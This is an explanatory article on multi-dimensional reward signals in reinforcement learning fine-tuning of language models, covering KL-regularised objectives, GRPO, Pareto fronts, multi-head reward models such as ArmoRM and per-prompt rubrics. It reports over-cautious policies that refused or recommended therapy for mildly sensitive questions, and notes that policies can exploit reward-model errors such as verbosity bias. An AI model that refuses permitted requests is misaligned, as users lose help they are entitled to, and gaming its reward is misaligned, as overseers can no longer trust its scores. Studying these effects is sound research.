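# Multi-dimensional reward signals in reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

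## What is a reward vector, and where does it enter training?

Developers train a language model in several stages, and at least one of the later stages usually uses reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, a scoring procedure grades the answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the simplest case, the grade is a single number. But people want answers to be useful, harmless, correct, and concise. A reward vector is a list of separate scores for one response, with one entry (a reward dimension) for each criterion.

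Training must still combine the separate scores somewhere between grading and the weight update, because each training step moves the model's weights in only one direction. Where and how it combines them determines which criterion takes priority when two conflict.

### Prompts, responses and the policy

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It draws each token at random from a probability distribution that depends on all the text before it. The same prompt can therefore produce many different responses, and the model assigns a probability to each. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The base model is the fixed model from which reinforcement learning starts. Training is online when the current policy writes the responses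 that the algorithm learns from, and each such response is a rollout.

This setting is simpler than most reinforcement learning, where a robot or game-player normally takes many actions in sequence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists the differences: the whole response counts as one action, one prompt and one response make up an episode, and the reward usually arrives once, at the end. Conversations and tool use can lengthen the episode. When there is only one action to choose, an example with three possible responses can illustrate most of the mathematics.

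Suppose the prompt asks how to open a locked door without the key, and the base model can give only three responses, all equally likely.

| Response | Base probability | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a full lesson in lock-picking | 1/3 | 2 | −1 |
| B: a general outline of how locks open | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| C: a refusal, with advice to call a locksmith | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The reward vectors are A = (2, −1), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 1). The base model's responses average 1 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness.

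### Where a score comes from

A short program can score some criteria, such as whether the answer to a sum is correct or how many words a response contains. No such program can measure helpfulness, so developers ask people to compare responses and then use those comparisons to train a reward model, which scores a response to a prompt in place of a human judge.

The usual reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the outcome of pairwise comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r, and that a judge prefers response i to response j with probability

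P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))).

When the gap is zero, the judge is equally likely to pick either response. With a gap of 1, the judge picks the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, 88% of the time. If the helpfulness scores in the table came from such a model, judges would call A more helpful than C 88% of the time.

As Lambert describes, developers build the reward model by taking a language model, attaching a small layer that outputs one number, and fitting it to a large set of comparisons. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the judge's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred response one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below, so fitting raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's.

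The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no predicted preference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this property to train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. For reward vectors, the property causes a problem because each score's zero point is arbitrary, so a helpfulness of 2 from one reward model and a harmlessness of 2 from another need not describe equally good responses. Gaps between scores are also hard to compare across reward models, because they measure how reliably judges pick one response over the other rather than how much the difference matters. A trivial improvement that everyone notices can produce a larger gap than an important one that people overlook.

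### The objective and its optimum

With a score in hand, the obvious aim would be to maximise its average. Trainers usually hold back, since the reward model is only a proxy and a policy that chases it without restraint ends up exploiting its mistakes. They add a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's distribution away from the base model's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses from the new policy, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the base probability. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the policy piles probability onto responses that the base model rarely produced. For one prompt the objective is

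J(p) = E_p[r] − beta · KL(p ‖ p_base),

where p is the policy, E_p means the average over its responses, and beta sets the price of moving. A large beta keeps the policy near the base model, and a small one lets it chase reward.

This objective has an exact solution:

p_opt(y) = p_base(y) · exp(r(y)/beta) / Z, with Z = E_base[exp(r/beta)].

The formula multiplies the base probability of each response y by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by Z so that the probabilities sum to one. Training of this kind reweights what the base model can already write, so a response with base probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

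The proof is short enough to give. Taking logarithms in the solution and rearranging yields r(y) = beta · ln(p_opt(y)/p_base(y)) + beta · ln Z. Put this into the objective and the base probabilities cancel, which leaves, as *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) sets out,

J(p) = beta · ln Z − beta · KL(p ‖ p_opt).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it vanishes only when p equals p_opt. So the optimum is unique, and its value is

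beta · ln E_base[exp(r/beta)].

This value is the highest score that any policy can reach on the prompt after subtracting the KL penalty. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, calls it a soft maximum of the reward when the base model gives every response the same probability. When beta is very large, the value approaches the base model's average reward, because the penalty keeps the policy close to the base model. As beta shrinks towards zero, it approaches the highest reward among the responses that the base model can produce. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) uses the same expression for a partial response, averaging over the ways the base model might finish it.

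The formula averages over the base model's responses and does not involve the trained policy, so one can estimate the value by sampling from the base model before any training. Adding a constant, such as 5, to every score raises the value by the same amount and leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

Dymetman traces the exponential form through statistical physics, control theory in the 2000s and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and remarks that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. The form describes the policy that training aims for, but real training takes a finite number of noisy steps and may not reach it. Some current recipes also omit the penalty, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to do mathematics with tools. Without a penalty, nothing in the objective stops the policy from putting all its probability on the top-scoring responses.

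### Training on helpfulness alone

For the same three responses, if beta is 1 and helpfulness is the only reward, the exponential factors are exp(2) = 7.39 for A, exp(1) = 2.72 for B and exp(0) = 1 for C. They sum to 11.11, and dividing by that sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Mean helpfulness rises from 1 to 1.58. Subtracting the KL penalty of 0.27 leaves 1.31, which matches the formula for the optimal value, ln(11.11/3) = 1.31. Mean harmlessness falls from 0 to −0.67 + 0.09 = −0.58.

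| beta | A | B | C | Mean helpfulness | Mean harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 1.32 | −0.32 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.58 | −0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.85 | −0.85 |

Harmlessness fell because the objective left out the harmlessness score, and the base model's helpful responses were also its harmful ones. A heavier KL penalty reduces the drop in harmlessness but gives up an equal amount of helpfulness. The example is deliberately extreme because its two scores always add up to 1, whereas real scores are less tightly related.

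### How GRPO turns scores into updates

The closed form describes the optimal policy, but training still needs an algorithm to move the model's billions of weights towards it. Much of the work on language models now uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The previous standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO drops this network and instead samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt (64 in the original experiments), using their average reward as the baseline.

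The advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

The update makes all of a rollout's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning that it scored above its group's average, and less likely if its advantage is negative. The algorithm also limits how much a single batch of rollouts can change the probability of any token, and it adds the KL penalty directly to the loss, with a coefficient of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*.

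Suppose the policy in the example produces A, B, B and C. Their helpfulness scores are 2, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The advantages are therefore 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41: the update pushes the lock-picking lesson up and the refusal down by the same amount, and does nothing to B. If all four rollouts had been B, every advantage would have been zero and the prompt would have taught the policy nothing about helpfulness. (The division would also have failed, so implementations such as the one in *OR Else* (2026) add a small constant to the denominator.)

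Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges advantages most on prompts where the rewards vary least. Suppose a program marks eight rollouts right or wrong. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 1 if half are right, but 2.65 if it is the only one. Lambert describes this as a bias towards prompts on which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail, and reports a proposal to drop the division. He adds, though, that a lone success on a hard problem may be exactly the signal worth amplifying. Because the division rescales the reward separately for each prompt, the same KL coefficient beta also restrains the policy less where the scores are close together.

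This form of GRPO uses one number per rollout. With a reward vector, the trainer can either combine the scores and then normalise the result, or normalise each dimension within the group and then combine the normalised scores. The two orders can give different updates.

### Scalarization and the Pareto front

A scalarization is any rule that turns a reward vector into one number, most commonly a weighted sum. With weights of 0.5 on helpfulness and 0.5 on harmlessness, all three responses in the example score 0.5, so every advantage is zero and the optimal policy is the base model. With all the weight on helpfulness, the same reward vectors lead to a policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The size of the effect is harder to predict, because weights do not translate linearly into performance, as Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Objective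 Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization*. A trainer can also maximise one dimension while holding the others above a threshold, as Agnihotri (2025) does in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*.

Without a scalarization, there may be no best policy, because one policy can score higher on helpfulness and another on harmlessness. Some outcomes can still be compared without weights. One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that no other outcome dominates, where no dimension can improve without another getting worse.

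A, B and C all lie on the front, and so does every mixture of them. Training on helpfulness alone moved the policy along the front. A fourth response, D = (0, 0), might be a rambling answer that neither helps nor warns. B dominates D because it is more helpful and equally harmless, so a policy that sometimes writes D can improve by writing B instead, without losing on either score. A falling harmlessness score may therefore reflect a real trade-off or an avoidable loss, and we can't tell which from that score alone.

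*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) argues for keeping rewards as vectors, though some researchers hold that a single well-chosen reward can express any goal. Using a single reward, the paper argues, requires knowing in advance the right way to combine the objectives into one number (the scalarization). In practice, engineers guess at weights, look at the resulting behaviour and guess again, and in doing so they settle trade-offs that belong to the people the system will affect. A single number also makes behaviour harder to explain. In the paper's example, a robot that has smashed a vase can report only that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower if it uses a scalar value, whereas with a vector it could report that swerving would have saved the vase and raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. Its owner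 could then object to the estimate or to the priority. The gain is more modest for language models because GRPO still needs a single number, but the choice of weights stays visible and can be changed without scoring everything again.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness at Anthropic in 2022

An early and influential example of conflicting criteria comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for assistance and chose the more helpful of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The first round yielded 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

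Reward models trained on only the helpfulness dataset or only the harmlessness dataset did much worse than chance on the other. This must be partly due to the design, since the two datasets contain different sorts of request and a refusal is a good answer mainly to those in the harmlessness dataset. Training on a mixture of both worked, and larger models did better. Raising the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

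At an earlier stage of the project, many of the policies answered any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated caution, recommending therapy to users who had voiced the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and already scores well on a hostile prompt. The data contained no examples of a better reply, because crowdworkers had always picked the worse one. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem. Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, described models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness as significantly more harmless than models trained for helpfulness alone.

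Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on a mixture of two kinds of preferences, and it produced a single number. The proportion of each kind in the mixture acted as its weight. The reward alone could not show which criterion a change came from, so they had to sort the prompts by type and plot the score for each type separately.

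## How is a reward model built to score several criteria?

Anthropic's 2022 reward model could not score helpfulness and harmlessness separately. A developer who wants separate scores has to build the reward model differently and usually collect different data.

### One output, several outputs or several models

A single scalar model requires the least annotation and computation. Its training data only needs to record which of two responses someone preferred, not why, and it scores a response in one pass through the network. However, it doesn't return a reward vector with a separate score for each criterion.

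At the other extreme, the developer trains a separate reward model for each dimension, such as one on helpfulness comparisons and another on harmlessness comparisons. Each model can have its own data and be retrained without changing the others. The compute required grows with the number of dimensions: scoring 64 rollouts on five criteria takes 320 passes through a network instead of 64. Combining independent models can also give worse results when they differ in quality. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one 2-billion-parameter model on preference pairs and another on ratings of several attributes, then combined their scores. The combination was worse than the preference model alone at picking the best of many sampled responses, because the rating model was weaker.

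A single network with several output heads falls between these extremes. A reward model turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state. A scalar head is a list of weights used to compute a score as a weighted sum of those numbers. To score several dimensions, the developer attaches one head per dimension and gets all the scores from the same pass. In a typical 8-billion-parameter model the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so each extra dimension adds only about 4,000 weights. Heads can also be more elaborate. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which scores research questions, keeps the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b frozen and trains a small Transformer as the head for each objective.

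*Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three reward model layouts, using a 7-billion-parameter model that takes images as well as text. With a single output, the model ranked 79.1% of pairs correctly. It reached 85.5% with separate heads that were trained first and then frozen while a second network learned to combine them, and 96.3% when the heads and the combined score were trained together. The test suited the last layout, though, because the correct rankings came from a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness scores, with GPT-4o supplying the scores and weights for each response. A network with the same structure as these labels has less to learn than one with a single output.

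### What the labels record

Heads need labels for each dimension, and datasets supply them as ratings or as comparisons. In HelpSteer, which Nvidia released in 2023, about 200 annotators in the United States rated responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. UltraFeedback is several times larger because GPT-4 rated the responses, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and overall quality. PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, uses comparisons instead. For each pair of responses, annotators choose the more helpful one and, separately, the safer one.

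Asking the two questions separately can expose a conflict. In the locked-door example, judges would pick the lock-picking lesson (A) over the refusal (C) as more helpful, and C over A as safer. Two heads can fit both verdicts. A scalar model trained on both cannot. If g is the gap between its scores for A and C, the total Bradley–Terry loss on the two verdicts is

ln(1 + exp(−g)) + ln(1 + exp(g)),

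which is smallest at g = 0. The model does best by scoring the two responses equally, and the score then carries no information about how they differ on either criterion.

Ratings record more than comparisons do, but many training sets convert ratings into comparisons by marking the response with the higher overall or average rating as the winner. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points out that a pair rated 1 and 5 then gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. A reward model that scores the winner one point higher has the same Bradley–Terry loss, 0.31, on both pairs, whereas regression on the original ratings would train it to predict a gap of 4 on one pair and 1 on the other. Comparisons made by people can recover some of this information, since judges disagree more often about close pairs, but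 a converted dataset always marks the higher-rated response as the winner and so contains no disagreement to learn from. The conversion also discards the level of quality, so a pair rated 1 and 2 gets the same label as a pair rated 4 and 5, although the first pair contains no good answer.

Ratings are difficult in their own way, because raters must use the same scale and score each dimension separately. The guidelines in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) tell raters to ignore safety when they score helpfulness from 0 to 3. A bare refusal gets 0 and a refusal that suggests a useful next step gets 1, so response C, which advises calling a locksmith, would get 1. Without such an instruction, a rater who dislikes a response may mark it down on every criterion, so that the separate scores end up measuring much the same thing.

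Good ratings are also scarce. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 human-rated responses from HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer. It ranked 66.0% of pairs correctly on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and 52.0% on RM-Bench, where guessing gives 50%. They then trained a second model in which the rating heads shared a backbone (the network beneath the heads) with a head for ordinary preferences, trained on 40,000 comparisons. Its rating heads scored 79.9% on RewardBench and 64.4% on RM-Bench. Sharing a backbone also helped the preference head, which improved from 64.2% to 71.0% on RewardBench in a 2-billion-parameter model.

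### ArmoRM, step by step

Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained their 2024 reward model, ArmoRM, on both kinds of data in sequence. They started from an existing 8-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry reward model, built on Meta's Llama 3, and froze its weights.

The first stage replaced the scalar head with 19 heads, one for each rated objective in a pool of eight datasets. HelpSteer supplied five objectives, UltraFeedback five and a dataset about computer code another five. The remaining four included a safe-or-unsafe label. The datasets used different scales (0 to 4 in HelpSteer, 1 to 10 in UltraFeedback), so the team rescaled every rating to run from 0 to 1. They kept the two helpfulness ratings as separate objectives, since different judges had followed different instructions. No response had all 19 ratings, and the training loss simply skipped the missing ones:

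loss = average over responses of the sum, over the objectives that have a rating, of (w_i · h − r_i)²,

where h is the hidden state, w_i the weights of head i and r_i the rating. With the backbone frozen, this is ordinary linear regression, and it ran on a CPU.

The second stage dealt with length. Most of the objectives correlated strongly with verbosity, so a policy trained on them could raise nearly every score by writing more. ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score v from each objective,

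r_i′ = r_i − λ_i · v,

and chooses λ_i so that the correlation between r_i′ and v is zero across the responses in UltraFeedback. Suppose three responses have verbosity scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and helpfulness scores of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6. The right multiplier is 1/3, and the adjusted helpfulness scores are 0.33, 0.53 and 0.33. The longest response has lost its lead over the shortest, while the middle one still comes first.

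This correction holds on average for one collection of responses, and the correlation may return as training moves the policy away from that collection. The subtraction also removes legitimate credit for length, since some questions need long answers. Correcting for length may not be enough either. Zhang and colleagues tested ODIN, which learns separate rewards for quality and length, on prompts unlike its training data. They used a larger reward model in place of human judges. Quality rose modestly when ODIN picked the best of several responses, but fell when ODIN was used to train a policy.

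The third stage added the gate, a small network that takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to one. The final score is the weighted sum of the adjusted objectives. The verbosity bias had to be corrected first because the gate could not have cancelled it without negative weights. The team trained the gate on about a million comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss and kept everything else frozen. Scores between 0 and 1 produce gaps too small for that formula, so the loss multiplies the gaps by a learned factor that starts at 100. With that starting factor, a gap of 0.02 becomes 2, which gives the higher-scoring response a predicted 88% chance of being preferred.

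For the locked-door responses, if the gate gave helpfulness a weight of 0.9 and harmlessness a weight of 0.1, A, B and C would score 1.7, 0.9 and 0.1. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, they would score −0.4, 0.2 and 0.8, reversing the ranking. The gate depends only on the prompt, so every rollout for a prompt gets the same weights. These weights come from the preference data rather than being set by a developer, although a developer can inspect them for any prompt.

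### Where ArmoRM's gain came from

On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0 against 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model that had supplied its backbone.

| RewardBench category | ArmoRM with gate | Bradley–Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.9 | 99.4 |
| Chat Hard | 76.8 | 65.1 |
| Safety | 92.2 | 87.8 |
| Reasoning | 97.3 | 86.4 |
| Prior sets (half weight) | 74.3 | 74.9 |
| Overall | 89.0 | 83.6 |

The two models are the same size but have different training data. ArmoRM's heads were trained on about 585,000 rated examples and its gate on about a million comparisons. Those comparisons included 80,000 from a project on step-by-step mathematics, which is also the source of the mathematics pairs in RewardBench's reasoning category. That category accounts for 2.4 of the 5.4 points gained overall. The paper does not test a Bradley–Terry model trained on the additional data, so its results don't show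 how much of the gain comes from the design and how much from the data.

Zhang and colleagues later trained an 8-billion-parameter model with joint heads on about one-sixteenth as much data as ArmoRM used. Both models scored 90.4 on the four main categories, so a model can reach that score with less data, though their model also had a newer backbone and more carefully selected comparisons.

*Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) provides a cleaner test. Wang, Wu and colleagues first trained reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 95,017 comparisons, reaching an average accuracy of 61.9% over four benchmarks. Two stronger language models then rated 18,800 responses on accuracy, compliance, clarity, coverage and fidelity. Fitting a single head to the mean of the five ratings raised average accuracy to 66.4%. Fitting five heads, one for each criterion, and averaging their outputs raised it to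 67.0%. Nearly nine-tenths of the improvement therefore came from the ratings, and the rest came from keeping the criteria separate. The separate heads helped more in the larger model (1.1 points) than in the smaller one (0.2).

If the same holds for ArmoRM, most of its gain came from the extra labels. But the ProbeRM experiment measures only how well the final score ranks responses. A developer may want separate scores for other reasons, such as changing the weights later, and then they can be useful even if accuracy improves little or not at all.

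### Multi-attribute models in 2025 and 2026

RewardBench soon became too easy for reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the leading models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *RewardBench 2*, mostly from prompts that no earlier benchmark had used. For most questions, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

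ArmoRM no longer leads on the newer tests. Wang, Wu and colleagues compared it with two other 8-billion-parameter reward models: their own, which has five heads, and Skywork v0.2, which is scalar.

| Model | Outputs | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | Teachers' preferences | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 19 and a gate | 65.4 | 53.4 | 67.6 | 53.6 | 60.0 |
| Skywork v0.2 | 1 | 71.5 | 60.8 | 70.0 | 56.5 | 64.7 |
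| ProbeRM | 5, averaged | 69.5 | 65.3 | 73.0 | 64.4 | 68.1 |

ArmoRM corrects for verbosity, but it still trails the scalar model on RM-Bench, which varies the length and formatting of responses to test whether style misleads the scorer. ProbeRM's lead over Skywork v0.2 falls from 3.4 points to 1.8 without the last test, which comes from educational applications and was assembled by ProbeRM's own developers. A stronger scalar model was also available. Skywork v0.2's successor, which also has 8 billion parameters, topped the ranking that Malik and colleagues published, with 84.1 on RewardBench 2. Multi-attribute models are therefore competitive on ranking accuracy but have no general advantage.

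The sources of labels have also changed. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) contains about 40,000 human comparisons, whereas the first two HelpSteer releases contained ratings by attribute. ProbeRM gets its ratings from language models. Its heads average 65.3% even on a backbone with no preference training, compared with 61.9% from comparisons alone. Zhang and colleagues' rating-only model had done poorly, so the value of ratings seems to depend heavily on where they come from and how the heads use them.

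Heads whose average ranks responses well may not measure different things. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested this by taking 200 good responses and damaging each in five ways, one for each dimension. Each kind of damage lowered its own head's score the most. But making a response less clear lowered the clarity score by 0.93 and the compliance score by 0.86, so those two heads overlap a great deal. Introducing factual errors lowered the accuracy score by only 0.15 on a scale from 1 to 5, so a policy trained on these scores would be penalized little for getting facts wrong.

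*Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) exam ​ines ordinary reward models with a benchmark called MRMBench. The benchmark freezes a reward model and trains a simple classifier on its hidden state to predict labels for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. No model ranked high on all six. In the easier version of the test, one 8-billion-parameter model scored 90.9% on harmlessness and 71.1% on helpfulness, while an older 13-billion-parameter model scored 54.5% and 74.5%.

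They also trained ten reward models and used each to train a policy. A reward model's accuracy on each dimension correlated above 0.8 with its policy's win rate on that dimension. But the ten reward models differed only in base model and amount of training data, so the better ones were probably better on every dimension at once. The correlations therefore do not establish that improving the reward model on one dimension improves the policy on that dimension. A classifier of this kind detects what information the hidden state contains, but the reward model's own score may not depend on that information.

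### Interference inside a scalar reward model

Training a reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness data can harm it before any policy has trained against it. To study this, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 reward models, one for each combination of six architectures, three training sets and three random seeds. The architectures were GPT-2 small, medium and large, and SmolLM2 with 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The training sets were the helpfulness part of Anthropic's comparisons, the harmlessness part, and both together. Each model output a single scalar.

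In all six architectures, the mixed model was less accurate than the average of the two specialists on held-out comparisons like those it had trained on. For SmolLM2, the gap shrank as model size increased, from 6.0 points to 4.0 to 1.0, which fits Bai and colleagues' finding that larger models handle mixed data better. GPT-2 showed no such trend.

Tanwar and Atanasova then tested the models on 17 helpfulness tasks and 8 harmlessness tasks from RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. In the tasks below, the model chooses between two responses, so random guessing is right 50% of the time.

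| Task | Harmlessness-only | Helpfulness-only | Mixed | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests to refuse (XSTest) | 98.7 | 11.5 | 86.1 | 0.86 |
| Safe requests that sound unsafe (XSTest) | 5.8 | 91.4 | 63.9 | 0.68 |
| Dangerous requests to refuse | 95.8 | 0.2 | 41.6 | 0.43 |
| Ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval Easy) | 17.8 | 87.4 | 88.4 | 0.93 |
| Off-target but plausible answers (LLMBar) | 74.3 | 23.5 | 21.4 | 0.24 |

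The specialists have nearly opposite preferences. The harmlessness model prefers a refusal almost everywhere, even when the request is innocent. It does well on LLMBar, where the worse response looks helpful but answers a different question, and Tanwar and Atanasova suggest on this basis that harmlessness training makes a model harder to fool. But on ordinary instructions it picks the better response only 17.8% of the time. A general bias against helpful-looking answers would produce both results.

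Retention, in the last column, measures what survives mixed training as the fraction of items that the mixed model gets right among those that at least one specialist gets right. It averages 0.57 on the helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on the harmlessness tasks. These figures can exaggerate the loss. When two specialists make opposite choices between two responses, one of them must be right, so at least one specialist gets nearly every item right and retention comes close to the mixed model's accuracy, as the table shows. A single model could match both specialists only by following the right one on each prompt. Even where the mixed model chose correctly, its scores were closer to zero than the specialists' scores. Contradictory comparisons would have that effect, since they pull the gap between two responses' scores towards zero.

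To find where the conflict arises, the study ranked the networks' neurons (individual units in their internal layers) by average activity on each type of data and switched off the top 10%. Switching off the harmlessness neurons in the harmlessness model lowered its score on harmlessness tasks by about 12 points and slightly improved its results on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the helpfulness neurons in the helpfulness model lowered its score on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised its score on harmlessness tasks by about 5. Switching off randomly chosen neurons had less effect, so the changes depend on which neurons are switched off.

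Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that each set of neurons also suppresses the opposite objective. A simpler explanation is that damage to a network tends to push its choices towards guessing, which lowers scores above 50% and raises scores below it. The harmlessness model started at 5.8% on safe requests that sound unsafe, so its 27-point gain moved it towards 50%.

The evidence about shared neurons is stronger. Of all the neurons in the helpfulness and harmlessness sets combined, about 50% were in both, compared with 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. Some of the excess may only reflect the specialists' common starting point, since a neuron active on all text would enter both sets. In the mixed model, switching off the shared neurons lowered scores by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while switching off those specific to one objective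 lowered them by at most 1.2.

The study then copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialist into the mixed model and checked whether the two copies changed its accuracy in the same direction. Agreement scores run from −1 (always opposite) to +1 (always the same). On harmlessness tasks, the score was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons, so the shared neurons carried conflicting signals in the two specialists. The harmlessness score comes from only eight tasks, however. On helpfulness tasks, the score was −0.04, too close to zero to indicate much conflict.

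All of these models are small by current standards. The largest has 1.7 billion parameters, and in its family the harm from mixing had nearly disappeared at that size. The experiments also cover only reward models with one output and do not include policy training, where the rewards themselves can conflict in a related way.

Separate heads might avoid some of this interference because they let the network score a response high on one criterion and low on another. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, identified the ten components in ArmoRM and in Skywork v0.2 that contributed most to the score on each kind of test pair. In Skywork, the lists for different dimensions were nearly the same, with overlaps of 0.82 to 1.00. In ArmoRM, they overlapped by 0.43 to 0.67. One would expect the lower overlap in ArmoRM if having several heads lets a network use different components for different criteria. But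 a component's measured contribution did not predict how much the score changed when Nadaf replaced that component's activity, and the two models differ in their training data as well as their heads. A more direct test would be to train scalar and multi-head versions of the same model on the same conflicting comparisons.

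## How are criteria written for individual prompts?

A reward model with several heads scores every response on the same dimensions, whatever the prompt. Fixed dimensions suit broad qualities such as helpfulness, but a good answer to a medical question depends on facts specific to the patient. A rubric instead lists weighted criteria written for a particular prompt, and a judge, usually another language model, checks the response against each one. The length and meaning of the reward vector therefore change from prompt to prompt.

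*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the criteria for a prompt that asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. A response earns 5 points for applying the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents, 4 for explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first, 3 for showing the arithmetic, 3 for using the patient's own values and 2 for interpreting one of his blood results. A seventh criterion, with a weight of −1, penalises leaving out the risks of correcting too fast.

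### Who writes the criteria and sets the weights

Doctors wrote the 48,000 criteria in HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. Language models usually write the rubrics for training sets, because experts would take too long to write tens of thousands of them. Gunjal and colleagues gave a model each question with a reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria, using GPT-4o for medicine and o3-mini for science. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria each.

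A mistaken criterion penalises correct responses throughout training. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore has several models draft a rubric for each question about an image, then keeps only the criteria that most drafts share. If there is a trustworthy reference answer, the drafting model also checks that it meets every essential criterion.

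Sampled responses can show which mistakes the policy tends to make, whereas a reference answer shows only what a good response contains. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the policy's errors to revise criteria while preserving what the original rubric was meant to require. Yu and colleagues instead use samples to choose prompts. They draw eight responses per prompt from the base model and keep the prompt only if at least one response gets no credit on an essential criterion. This cut one dataset from 38,870 prompts to 9,551.

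Weights often start as labels. Gunjal and colleagues use a generator to label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, then convert the labels to weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) lists other options: learning the weights from preference data, deriving them from correlations between criteria, or adapting them during training. It also notes that criteria with equal weights can have unequal effects. If a judge's graded scores separate good from bad responses by 0.8 on one criterion and 0.2 on another, the first has four times the influence.

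The labels may matter less than expected. In an ablation by Gunjal and colleagues, a policy trained without labels scored 38.8% on HealthBench questions, compared with 37.2% with them. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Dropping the pitfalls had no effect, which Gunjal and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of predicting a model's mistakes. Inconsistent wording may also have contributed. The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric describes a fault ("does not mention the risks"), while the one in the paper's science example describes avoiding a fault, yet both carry a weight of −1. Taken literally, the science item would subtract a point from a response that avoids the fault.

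### Criteria that a program can check

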